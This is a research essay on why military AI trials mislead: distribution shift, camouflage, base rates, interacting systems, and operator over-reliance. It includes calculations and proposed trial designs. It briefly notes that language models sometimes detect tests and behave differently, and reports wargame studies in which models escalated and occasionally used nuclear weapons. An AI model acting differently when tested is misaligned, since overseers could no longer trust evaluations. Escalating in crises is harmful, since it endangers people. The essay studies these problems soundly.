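In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target-recognition program that had done well in perfect conditions. Its first data came from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time, according to the Defense One report *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

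The 90% figure was the program's confidence in its answers, not its accuracy. Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the perfect conditions, so the size of the fall to 25% is unknown. The program's confidence worried him more than its errors.

A system can pass on the range and fail in the field because of distribution shift, which means that the data it receives in use differ from the data it was trained on. A recognition model learns which features of its training pictures go with each label. From the side, a missile launcher might have a long profile and a raised tube, while from above it might be a thin rectangle. A model trained only on side views will not find the features it relies on in a view from above, but it will still produce an answer. Its confidence score usually reflects how much better the picture fits one label than the others, so the score can stay high even for a picture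 unlike any in the training set.

This could mislead even a careful operator. By the rule given earlier, an operator who considers a wrongful strike five times as bad as a missed target should follow the machine only if it is right more than 83% of the time. A confidence score of 90% appears to meet that threshold.

The obvious remedy is to collect pictures from more angles. Companies that build driverless cars can do this for pedestrians and streetlights, but few people can photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with synthetic pictures generated from real ones. This probably helps, but a developer with no real pictures from above will find it hard to check whether the synthetic ones look right.

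### Snow, jungle and Maven

Maven's recognition rate varies widely with conditions. Its best-known rate is 60%, against 84% for human analysts. The same Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, put Maven below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times. The article gives no rate for analysts in those conditions, but they presumably did worse too.

A change of background can also lower a system's success rate. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan did so 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

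A system's average score on a test range depends heavily on which days the testers chose. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in clear weather and 30% of the time in bad weather. If 95% of the test pictures come from clear days, it will score 87%. In a winter war with clear weather one day in three, the same model will be right 50% of the time. A commander could have predicted this drop from separate scores for each kind of weather.

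Distribution shift can often be fixed once somebody notices it. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explains that Maven's models were not adapted to snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. American staff gathered more satellite pictures and had companies retrain the models overnight on images of the long column of tanks heading to Kyiv, and the models began to detect things. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that by May the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, with a record of 267 in one day. But retraining is laborious, because a single model might need 10,000 accurately labelled pictures, and the war kept producing new sights, such as tanks with their turrets blown off.

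The rates from 2021 and 2024 are old, and the models have very likely improved since then. More recent public sources claim good performance but don't give recognition rates. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington research institute, says that the system's performance has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024. It reports that about 20 people in those exercises matched a targeting staff of more than 2,000, which is a measure of productivity rather than recognition accuracy. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's image recognition in 2023, claims "high accuracy" in its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

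In 2025 the agency was still working on its first attempt at common criteria for judging such models across defence and intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI*. Without common criteria, two offices that both report 80% may have measured different things.

### An opponent who looks for the gap

Snow makes a detector fail by accident, but an enemy looks for whatever makes it fail and then does that every time. Suppose a detector detects everyone who walks towards it and no one who hides under a cardboard box. If 95 out of 100 people in a trial walk and the other five hide under boxes, it scores 95%, but it would score zero against an enemy who has discovered the box trick.

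Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* describes how Marines evaded a detector from DARPA's Squad X programme, a story retold in Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. The Marines spent six days walking around in front of the detector to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to touch the robot that carried it without being noticed, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

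The story is an anecdote from a DARPA official, Phil Root, rather than an experiment. It doesn't include how many Marines the detector would have caught that day if they had walked normally. Scharre himself said in 2023 that the result no longer indicated what AI could do. The Marines had also spent nearly a week with the detector. Few enemies could arrange that, though an enemy in a long war would have months to experiment.

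A detector that soldiers can fool by somersaulting for 300 metres still has some value, because they can do little else on the way. But a human sentry would have heard the soldiers in the test giggling, so a unit puts itself in danger if it sends its sentries away because the detector did well against people who walked.

Ukrainian developers face the same problem with camouflage. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in massive offensives, where targets are in the open. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. His figure is a rough estimate, and he didn't say how many of those targets a person would find. But he sells semi-autonomous drones and has no obvious reason to understate what they can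 do.

Test results also go out of date when the enemy adapts. In *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026), a former director of analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency calls computer vision mature and argues that American agencies use it too little. But she warns that models trained on fixed sets of images may quickly become obsolete as adversaries modify their equipment and use deception. This matters most in targeting, where a model may have to tell a T-72 tank from a T-90.

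Pierson complains that approval processes prevent rapid updates to models. That is a real drawback, but every update also makes the old test results weaker evidence, as happened with the X-62A's software. A short standard test after every update would reduce this problem, as long as someone keeps adding the enemy's latest tricks to it.

Jamming, like camouflage, can make a system that passed on the range fail in the field. Early in the war, the American company Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine, where they struggled against Russian electronic warfare. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans (Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*). Anduril replied that everyone was having problems with jamming. It redesigned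 the drone and says the new version met performance standards in Ukraine and in the US government's electronic-warfare tests.

### When real targets are rare

A change in the base rate alone can make a detector mislead its users, even if the weather, the terrain and the enemy's behaviour are exactly the same as on the range.

The detector in this example flags 95% of real targets (its *sensitivity*) and leaves 95% of harmless objects unflagged (its *specificity*). On the range, half of the objects are targets, while in the field only 2% are. The table shows the results for 1,000 objects in each place.

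| | Range | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 500 | 20 |
| Harmless objects | 500 | 980 |
| Targets flagged (95%) | 475 | 19 |
| Harmless objects flagged (5%) | 25 | 49 |
| Total alarms | 500 | 68 |
| **Share of alarms that are right** | **95%** | **28%** |

The detector classifies 950 of the 1,000 objects correctly in both places, so its maker can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. But harmless objects are so common in the field that 5% of them outnumber nearly all of the targets. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and base rate *b*, Bayes' rule gives

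$$\Pr(\text{target} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{sb}{sb + (1-c)(1-b)}$$

which for the field gives 0.019/(0.019 + 0.049), or about 28%.

Testers use so many targets to get enough chances to see whether the detector finds them. If only 20 objects in 1,000 were targets, a whole day on the range would give them only 20 chances. The sensitivity and specificity they measure with more targets should still hold in the field if nothing else changes.

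The operators, however, learn on the range how often an alarm is right, because they find out after each one. After 100 alarms, about 95 of them right, they would naturally conclude that an alarm almost always means a target. If they follow every alarm in the field, 49 of their 68 decisions will be wrong. Trust that was well calibrated on the range becomes over-reliance in the field, even though neither the operators nor the machine has changed.

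By the earlier rule, an operator who considers a wrongful strike ten times as bad as a missed target should act on an alarm only if it has at least a 91% chance of being right. Following alarms met that standard on the range but clearly does not in the field. Operators would probably notice the difference within a dozen or so alarms if they were promptly told what was in each truck, but in war they may never find out.

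Maven's early deployment in Somalia may be a real case of this. Kraus reports that its detections were wrong more than half the time, even after a contractor had helped the operators to use it. A detector with 95% sensitivity and specificity would have the same problem if fewer than 5% of the objects it examined were targets. Poor models could also explain the errors, and Kraus does not give the base rate, so we cannot separate the two causes. The operators did not trust the software too much, and had already disconnected it once because they found it useless.

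Better detectors help, but testers will struggle to prove on a range that they are good enough. If 2% of objects are targets, a detector can flag only about one harmless object in 1,000 for 95% of its alarms to be right. To show this with the usual 95% confidence, testers would have to present about 3,000 harmless objects and get no false alarms. They could get that many objects from recorded video, but not from a day on the range with 50 trucks.

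The base rate also depends on where people point the detector. If analysts have used other intelligence to track a convoy from a missile depot, perhaps half of its vehicles are targets, and an alarm deserves nearly as much trust as on the range. The same alarm during a sweep of a whole province deserves much less. An operator who knows only the advertised accuracy cannot tell how much to trust an alarm in either situation.

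### Boats that stopped

Some failures occur without unusual conditions or an enemy. In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and idled, and personnel worked through the night to tow them to shore, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. In a follow-up report, four sailors wrote that the company's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless somebody corrected the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

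*The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report published in Dawn, describes two more accidents that followed that summer. In July, a drone boat stalled during a test off California, and while officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat from a rival maker ran into it and vaulted over its deck. The makers were Saronic and BlackSea. Some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

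A system can fail even when every part works as its maker intended. Stopping is probably sensible for a lone boat that receives instructions it cannot use, but in a group, a stationary boat is an obstacle. Testing one boat at a time would not reveal this. The number of pairs that could interact also grows quickly, from one with two boats to 45 with ten and 435 with 30.

People are part of these combinations too. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson recalls a 2001 strike in Afghanistan. The device holding the target's coordinates ran out of battery. When it came back on, it had reset the coordinates to its own position, and the strike hit the Americans who had called for it. It may be reasonable for such a device to show its own position when it starts up, but a tester would have found the danger only by letting the battery die halfway through a strike request.

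Displays can cause milder problems. In Somalia, Maven's software assessed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using it. A frame-by-frame test could easily have missed the problem. At 30 frames per second, a model that finds a person in 90% of frames still misses that person in about three frames every second.

Manson also describes efforts to put Maven's models on naval drones. Video demonstrations, including one for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, showed the models could identify Chinese destroyers. But spray on a small boat's lens could interrupt tracking, and engineers struggled to fit the models to the various companies' craft.

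### What a failed trial is worth

Anduril replied to the reports about its products that trials exist to find faults. The company argues that large exercises bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for problems to surface. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that, according to the company, engineers fixed the boats' software before testing resumed.

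This is a good argument as far as the boats are concerned. It was worth a night of towing to discover a fault that could have left 30 boats motionless in front of an enemy. If a programme never reports a failure, its tests may just be easy.

The argument is weaker for a product already on sale. In November 2025 one of Anduril's Altius drones fell 8,000 feet to the ground in an Air Force test, and a second crashed soon afterwards. Reuters reports that the company had already described Altius as battle-ready and said it had sent hundreds to Ukraine. Anduril calls such incidents isolated examples across hundreds of tests, but Reuters could not determine how many Altius flights had failed. Without that figure and the total number of flights, the two crashes don't show how often the drone fails.

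Another advantage of ranges over war is that testers know where every target is, whereas a unit in combat may never learn what its detector missed. Testers can also repeat the same approach 50 times, changing only the angle or the camouflage, to find out which change caused a failure.

Testers can also make a trial harsher than combat. They could jam every link at once, hide every target, fill the area with harmless trucks and switch off the power at the worst moment, a combination that a real enemy might never manage. They can have a good deal of confidence in a system that still works. The Marines with their cardboard box gave the detector a harsh trial of this kind in one day.

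A harsh trial is good for finding faults but poor for estimating how often a system will fail in ordinary use. The detector's score of zero out of eight doesn't mean it would miss every soldier on patrol, and a sentry who had seen only that trial might trust it too little. To predict the error rate in the field, testers need ordinary weather, ordinary behaviour and a realistic share of harmless objects. An armed force needs both kinds of trial, and should tell operators which kind produced the figure they see. Language models complicate testing because they sometimes detect a test and behave differently in it.

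A system can fail in the field because nobody fixed a fault that testing had found. Years before Patriot shot down the Tornado, operational tests had shown that it could mistake aircraft for missiles. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) similarly found that the Navy's programme office for the MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance drone, had not corrected deficiencies from developmental testing. Some of these prevented the Navy from starting initial operational tests, yet by March 2025 it had received 20 of the 27 aircraft it planned to buy.

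## Can a trial show how people will rely on AI in war?

A trial can also mislead about the people who use a machine. Even if the weather, targets and software on a range matched those of a war exactly, the operators would still know that they were in a trial, that nobody would die and that they would soon go home. The external validity of a result about reliance depends on how much such differences change how carefully people check the machine. Some differences probably make operators look more careful than they would be in war, and others less careful. The most important is probably that researchers deliberately make the machine wrong far more often than it would be in war.

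### Watched, rested and safe

People tend to take more care when somebody is watching, so a trial with observers probably understates over-reliance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which filming people as they searched images for a target improved their detection overall but did not reduce their tendency to miss rare targets.

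People probably check an AI's advice less in a trial than they would if lives depended on the answer. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for some targets helped people find rare ones, although rarity affected their performance more than reward did. But people who think a missile is coming at them, as the Patriot crew did before shooting down the Tornado, may accept a wrong warning more readily than a volunteer at a desk would.

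*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) provides some military evidence on fatigue. Thirty-six active-duty personnel, all trained for the job, searched sonar images of the sea floor for planted objects that resembled real threats. They stayed awake for about 24 hours and completed four sessions of up to three hours each. In three sessions, an automatic aid circled possible targets, and the operators accepted or rejected each circle. The aid missed some targets and circled some harmless objects, as the systems in service do.

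The operators accepted 27% of the wrong circles when they were rested, 21% in the session after midnight and 23% the next morning. Tiredness did not seem to make them more willing to accept bad advice, but the tired sessions always came last, so practice may have hidden some of the effect of tiredness. The operators did become worse at recognising their own mistakes. Their average confidence in false detections rose from 2.1 to 2.5 on a five-point scale, even though their trust in the aid fell. In real missions, confidence ratings help determine what the navy sends to investigate an object.

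Even a trial that lasts a whole night is short compared with a war. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites research in which people became worse at noticing rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watched for them. It also supports the critics' argument that people come to trust a very reliable machine too much. A short trial would therefore understate over-reliance. The decline in attention over hours is well established, but there is much less evidence about how trust grows over months, because few researchers can keep a crew in an experiment for that long.

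### Orders, quotas and blame

People in a trial usually know that somebody chose the problems, and they may guess that some of the machine's answers are wrong. In the Air Force's MASH experiment, the organisers asked participants to look for faults. This probably makes over-reliance look rarer than it is, although no experiment on soldiers seems to have measured by how much.

In war a commander may also be demanding more targets, but few experiments give anyone that role. Experiments without a commander probably understate over-reliance too, though the evidence for this is testimony such as the artillery targeter's. Kahn and colleagues suggest that laboratory experiments with teams could test what happens when an organisation instructs people, through its procedures, to trust a machine more than they should. For example, researchers could give every team the same recommendations, but set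 half the teams a quota and let the rest work at their own pace.

Fear of blame could make officers at war either more or less likely than volunteers in a trial to follow an AI's recommendation. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, even when the result was the same. If an officer's superiors think this way, wrongly rejecting a strike is safer for the officer's career than wrongly approving one, and officers at war would be more cautious than volunteers. But some units may require officers to explain their decision only when they override the software. Agreeing is then safer, and a trial without that rule would understate over-reliance.

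### When errors are rare

Researchers make the AI's advice wrong so often because they need enough mistakes to measure. About half of the advice was wrong in the West Point cadets' 516 easier rounds. If only 2% had been wrong, there would have been about ten wrong answers, and cadets who followed 8% of them would have made, on average, fewer than one mistake across all those rounds.

People are worse at detecting things that are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

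Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether experts doing their real jobs miss more targets when those targets are rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the daily work of 14 radiologists. They added the scans slowly enough to keep cancer at about 1% of cases, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted one. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer. The 14 radiologists had missed 30% of the cancers in their daily work, while the six missed 12% in the laboratory. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in daily work.

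Evans and colleagues accept that the clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways. For instance, the radiologists knew in the laboratory that they were in a study. This makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to rarity, but that matters less here because a military trial differs from war in similar ways. Whatever the cause, the radiologists performed much better in the test session than at work. They missed more cancers when they believed the patients were real, so higher stakes did not remove the effect.

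In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People demanded more evidence before they reported a target, and professionals did not differ significantly from novices in this respect. People did not become significantly worse at telling targets from other objects.

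An operator who checks a machine is also searching for something rare, namely its mistakes. A simple model from *signal detection theory*, the standard mathematics of such decisions, shows how the same change could affect the results. Suppose that each check gives the operator an impression of how suspicious a recommendation looks. On a numerical scale, right recommendations average 0 and wrong ones average *d*, and both vary around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The operator rejects everything above a threshold *t*. If a share *e* of the recommendations is wrong, and accepting a wrong one is *k* times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold that does the least harm is

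$$t = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{1-e}{k\,e}$$

When errors become rarer, *e* falls and the best threshold rises. The table shows the results for an operator with *d* = 2 and *k* = 10.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | 50% | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | −0.15 | 0.95 | 1.80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 2% | 15% | 42% |
| Right recommendations rejected | 56% | 17% | 4% |

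The operator has the same skill and values in all three columns. But a researcher who made half of the advice wrong would report an acceptance rate of 2%, when the rate in the field would be 42%.

This operator does not over-rely on the machine in any of the columns, because the threshold is always the best one for the machine's accuracy and the harm from errors. Evans and colleagues similarly think that reluctance to report rare things is usually sensible, though perhaps not in cancer screening. An experiment in which the machine errs often therefore understates how much wrong advice people will accept in war. It understates *over-reliance* only if people in war check the machine even less than its good record justifies.

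*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which introduces a questionnaire on complacency, defines it partly as checking less often than one should, and cites research linking it to highly reliable systems. In one of the cited studies, people detected more of a machine's failures when it failed more often, but they still did worse than people who did the task by hand. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes a similar problem with computer aids for finding cancer in mammograms. The aids help when they are right, but when they are wrong, people miss more cancers and raise more false alarms.

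On the other hand, laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect of rarity. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, which operators in war seldom do. In one road-hazard task, it appeared only with such feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to see the rare category where it wasn't, which for an operator would mean finding fault with good recommendations. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, possibly because journals published the striking results and left out others.

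Nobody seems to have tested the same soldiers with a machine that is often wrong and one that is rarely wrong, so any correction to the published rates is a guess. The radiologists' miss rate was 2.5 times as high at work as in the laboratory, and in Wolfe's experiment the miss rate rose about fourfold. If the share of wrong advice the cadets accepted rose from 8% by similar factors, it would reach roughly 20 to 35% with a machine that was usually right. The sonar operators' rates of 21 to 27% fall in this range, but the navy keeps their aid's error rate secret, so its errors may not have been rare. Experiments with frequent errors probably understate the share of wrong advice people would accept from a machine that is rarely wrong, perhaps severalfold, though the size of the gap is much less certain than its existence.

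### Three thousand mistakes, all caught

Rare errors also make it hard to prove that operators are careful. Suppose an army wants 95% confidence that its operators accept fewer than one in 1,000 wrong recommendations. If they accepted exactly one in 1,000, the chance that they would catch *n* wrong ones in a row would be 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The trial has to be long enough for that chance to fall to 5%:

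$$0.999^{\,n} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

The operators would therefore have to face about 3,000 wrong recommendations and catch them all. If 2% of the machine's recommendations are wrong, they would have to review 150,000 to see that many. At five minutes each, this would take 12,500 hours, or about 31 eight-hour shifts for each of 50 operators.

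If operators accepted just one wrong recommendation, the trial would need to include about 4,700 wrong recommendations, or 237,000 recommendations in total. Even operators who accept only one wrong recommendation in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of catching all 3,000.

The standard of one in 1,000 is reasonable at the scale of modern targeting. A system that produces 5,000 recommendations a day, Maven's reported capacity, would produce 100 wrong ones a day at an error rate of 2%. Operators who accepted one in 1,000 of these wrong recommendations would let one through every ten days. If they accepted a quarter, they would let through 25 a day.

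The calculation assumes that all operators are equally likely to accept a wrong recommendation. But perhaps most of them check everything and a few have stopped checking altogether. A trial could reach 3,000 wrong recommendations with 30 operators who each caught 100. If none of those 30 were careless, nearly 10% of the whole force could still be, at the same level of confidence. Giving the same 30 operators more recommendations would not lower that figure, so the trial would need more operators.

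A much smaller trial can detect a serious problem. If operators accept about a quarter of wrong recommendations, roughly 290 wrong ones are enough to estimate that rate to within five percentage points, as long as the mistakes are not concentrated among a few operators. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, the operators would review about 14,400 in total, less than a tenth of the number for the stricter proof.

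### A trial with hidden errors

Making half of the advice wrong would reduce the number of recommendations needed from 150,000 to 6,000, but operators would then expect errors and look for them. A better trial would plant errors at a realistic rate and run until operators had seen enough of them.

The testers recruit 60 ordinary analysts from several units and randomly assign half of them to work with the software and half without it. Both groups watch the same recorded video. The testers already know what each vehicle in it was, and harmless vehicles are as common as they are in the field. The analysts spend the first few weeks just getting used to the work. Then the testers start altering some of the software's labels, keeping the total share of wrong labels at the 2% they expect in service. If the 30 analysts with the software each review 100 labels a shift for 40 shifts, they will see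 120,000 labels, of which 2,400 are wrong.

The analysts agree beforehand that the trial may include planted errors, but they aren't told when the errors will appear or how many there will be. Evans's radiologists also consented in advance. Airports routinely do something similar. According to Becker and colleagues, many countries require a system that projects images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags. Screeners learn that an image was fake as soon as they spot it.

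Planting too many errors would change the behaviour the testers want to measure. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students searched 250 images, of which 10% contained a target. In another block the researchers added 50 images that all had targets, which raised the overall share to 25%, and the students found more of the targets in the original 250. Another of their experiments showed that the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. The planted errors should therefore resemble the mistakes the software makes. If testers plant only trucks mislabelled as launchers, analysts may become good at spotting those and remain poor at spotting launchers the software missed.

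Using recorded video also keeps the trial safe. The hospital blocked the planted scans from its official reports, and if the block had failed, it would have produced a report on a patient who did not exist. In live targeting, a planted error that slipped through could lead to a strike on the wrong vehicle.

The analysts work shifts as long as those in operations, including nights, and answer messages while they work. On randomly chosen days, a commander asks for a certain number of targets by noon, so that the testers can measure the effect of pressure separately. In a random 5% of cases, analysts in the software group give their own answer before they see the label. Doing this every time would make them look at each vehicle more carefully than they might in war.

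The group without software shows how many mistakes are due to the software. Suppose the software labels some school buses as launchers, and 25% of the analysts who see the label agree. If 10% of the analysts without the software make the same mistake, the label accounts for 15 percentage points. The comparison also reveals omission errors, such as launchers that analysts without the software find but analysts with it miss.

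In Australia in 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had participants decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). The software had no significant influence, at least in fairly simple scenes where people felt confident in what they saw themselves. They may not have needed the labels, so a trial also needs scenes that are hard to judge by eye.

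The sonar study by Smith and colleagues appears to come closest to this design among published military trials. It had trained operators, planted targets, an aid with realistic errors and long sessions through the night. The operators found 79% of the main targets both with the aid and in a session without it. But each set of images contained five of these targets, while operators on real missions often find none. The operators were always rested for the session without the aid, so the study can't show whether the aid helped or harmed them when they were tired. They also knew that they were in a study and on camera.

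After the trial, the army could compare the analysts' decisions with logs from operations. Suppose analysts in the trial rejected 75% of the wrong labels and 3% of the right ones, or about 4.4% of all labels. If analysts in a war reject only 1% of all labels, better software cannot fully explain the drop, because analysts who behaved as they did in the trial would reject 3% even if every label were right. They have probably started to check less or become more reluctant to object. An independent team could estimate how many wrong labels analysts accept by rechecking a random sample of the accepted ones.

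### Crises have no test range

This design works for vehicles because each one either is a launcher or isn't. Plans and predictions often have no clear right answer. *From Reliability to Fit* points out that a plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed despite poor reasoning. Decisions in a crisis between states are even harder to test, because nobody can stage a real crisis on a range. Researchers therefore use wargames, in which players act out a conflict and choose what their side does.

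For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues ran a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts. Language models played the part of the human teams in simulations. The models and the humans broadly agreed, but differed significantly in some individual actions and in their strategic tendencies. The comparison helps show whether a model would choose as an expert would, but it cannot show whether experts would follow a model's advice, because the human and simulated teams played separately.

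A later study, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), examines how much models' answers vary when they respond in their own words instead of choosing from a list. It also summarises research by Rivera and colleagues in which models playing against one another tended to escalate, entered arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Both wargame studies date from 2024, so current models may behave differently.

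Inconsistency could matter a great deal to people who rely on a model. Suppose a model, given the same crisis 100 times, recommends a blockade 60 times and negotiations 40 times. A staff that asks once will see a single well-argued answer and may never learn that it could easily have received the other. But the study measures only the models' answers, so it doesn't show how many staffs would accept the first answer they got.

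Researchers could measure deference in a wargame by giving every team the same crisis and an AI model as adviser, then having the model recommend a blockade to half of the teams, chosen at random, and talks to the rest. If 60% of the teams advised to blockade chose to do so, compared with 30% of the teams advised to hold talks, the advice would have shifted the decision by 30 percentage points. Researchers would need about 84 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. At four people per team, that is 336 experts, well over the number in Lamparth's study.

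Such an experiment would show how strongly the model influenced people but not whether they relied on it too much, because nobody knows whether a blockade or talks would have been right. The researchers could also plant a factual error that teams could check, such as a summary that lists 12 enemy ships when the team's intelligence reports list four. They could then count how many teams noticed the error and test whether those that missed it were more likely to choose the blockade.

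## What reduces over-reliance, and do testing rules cover it?

In the laboratory, psychologists have found several ways to get people to check a machine's advice more carefully. The main experiments used students, online volunteers and civilian pilots, so how much these methods would help soldiers is largely a guess. Testing rules could require armed forces to find out, but the most detailed American rules cover weapons, not software that only gives advice.

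### Answering before the machine does

One remedy is to hide the machine's answer until the analyst has written down their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this, along with making people wait for the advice or ask for it, on online volunteers swapping an ingredient to cut a meal's carbohydrates. Taken together, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than a design that showed the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit was larger for those who enjoy effortful thinking.

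An army can order its analysts to use software they dislike, so the poor ratings matter less than they would for a commercial product, but the extra time matters more. The method also works only if the analyst has something to judge before seeing the software's output. An analyst can classify a vehicle before seeing the software's label, but when software searches a province and nominates a building, nobody has looked at that building beforehand.

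The West Point cadets all answered before seeing the AI's advice, which may be one reason they followed so little wrong advice. The study can't show what difference this made because no cadets saw the advice first. Answering first also records the analyst's unaided judgement, which ordinary logs lack, so an army could measure reliance during normal work by using this method on a small random share of cases.

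### Confidence scores

A confidence score can help people choose which advice to take. In the earlier example of 100 disputed contacts, the machine was right about 80, and following wrong advice was ten times as harmful as rejecting right advice. An operator who always followed the machine did 200 units of harm, and one who ignored it did 80. Suppose the machine now marks half of its answers "high confidence" and is right about 98% of those and 62% of the rest. An operator who follows only the high-confidence answers does about 41 units of harm, 10 from following wrong answers and 31 from rejecting right ones.

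This works only if the scores track how often the machine is right. If the machine is actually right 80% of the time in both halves, the same operator causes 140 units of harm and would have done better to ignore it.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested the idea on 30 instructor pilots. Each flew 28 approaches in a simulator, with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft and advised them how to respond. Half of them knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its current confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to try something else when the first response didn't work. However, this aid's confidence scores were informative, whereas scores like those of the Air Force's target-recognition program, which was 90% confident and right about 25% of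 the time, would have misled the pilots.

### Explanations that people can check

Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the explanation is much easier than doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies, with 731 participants, in which people tried to find the way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was difficult, an explanation that was easy to follow let people spot a wrong answer without solving the maze themselves. Explanations that saved people little effort did little to reduce over-reliance.

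This fits the earlier research in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. If an explanation is laborious to check, people may not check it but may still be reassured by it. An analyst can check a box drawn around the supposed launch tube in a photograph in a second, but might need an hour to check a paragraph saying that activity at the site "is consistent with" a missile unit, because they have to find the reports behind it. Some explanations also pass every check the analyst can make from a desk, even when the advice is wrong. For example, "This site matches the official target record" would have been true of the school at Minab.

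The Israeli targeting study is the closest thing to military evidence, but it can't show whether extra detail improved officers' judgement or only made them more willing to approve strikes.

### Practice with failures

Operators can also learn about a machine's errors by seeing some in training. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses in training later checked more of the information they needed to verify the aid's advice, but still not all of it. The sample was very small, and participants had little time to forget the lesson before the later session.

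The US Army added similar practice for Patriot crews after the shootdowns of 2003, but it made other changes at the same time, and nobody has published a comparison with crews who trained the old way. Kahn and colleagues had no untrained cadets for comparison in their West Point study either, because the academy teaches all cadets to work with AI, whatever their degree subject. The researchers accept that they "cannot definitively prove" that the training made the difference. An army could get a much better answer cheaply by giving a randomly chosen half of its next intake of analysts a week of practice with a faulty aid, then testing everyone six months later.

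### A second pair of eyes

The experimental evidence for having a second person review each recommendation is discouraging, though this is the most natural remedy for an army, which already works through layers of approval. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on a flight task. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the aid failed to flag (omission errors) and to follow its wrong directives (commission errors). Instruction about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

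The crews shared a screen and could leave the checking to each other. A more independent review should catch more errors. Suppose two analysts each accept 25% of wrong recommendations when working alone. If the second judges the same cases without seeing the first one's answers, and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 6% of wrong recommendations will get past both. If the second sees which cases the first approved, and accepts 80% of the wrong recommendations among them, 20% will get past both.

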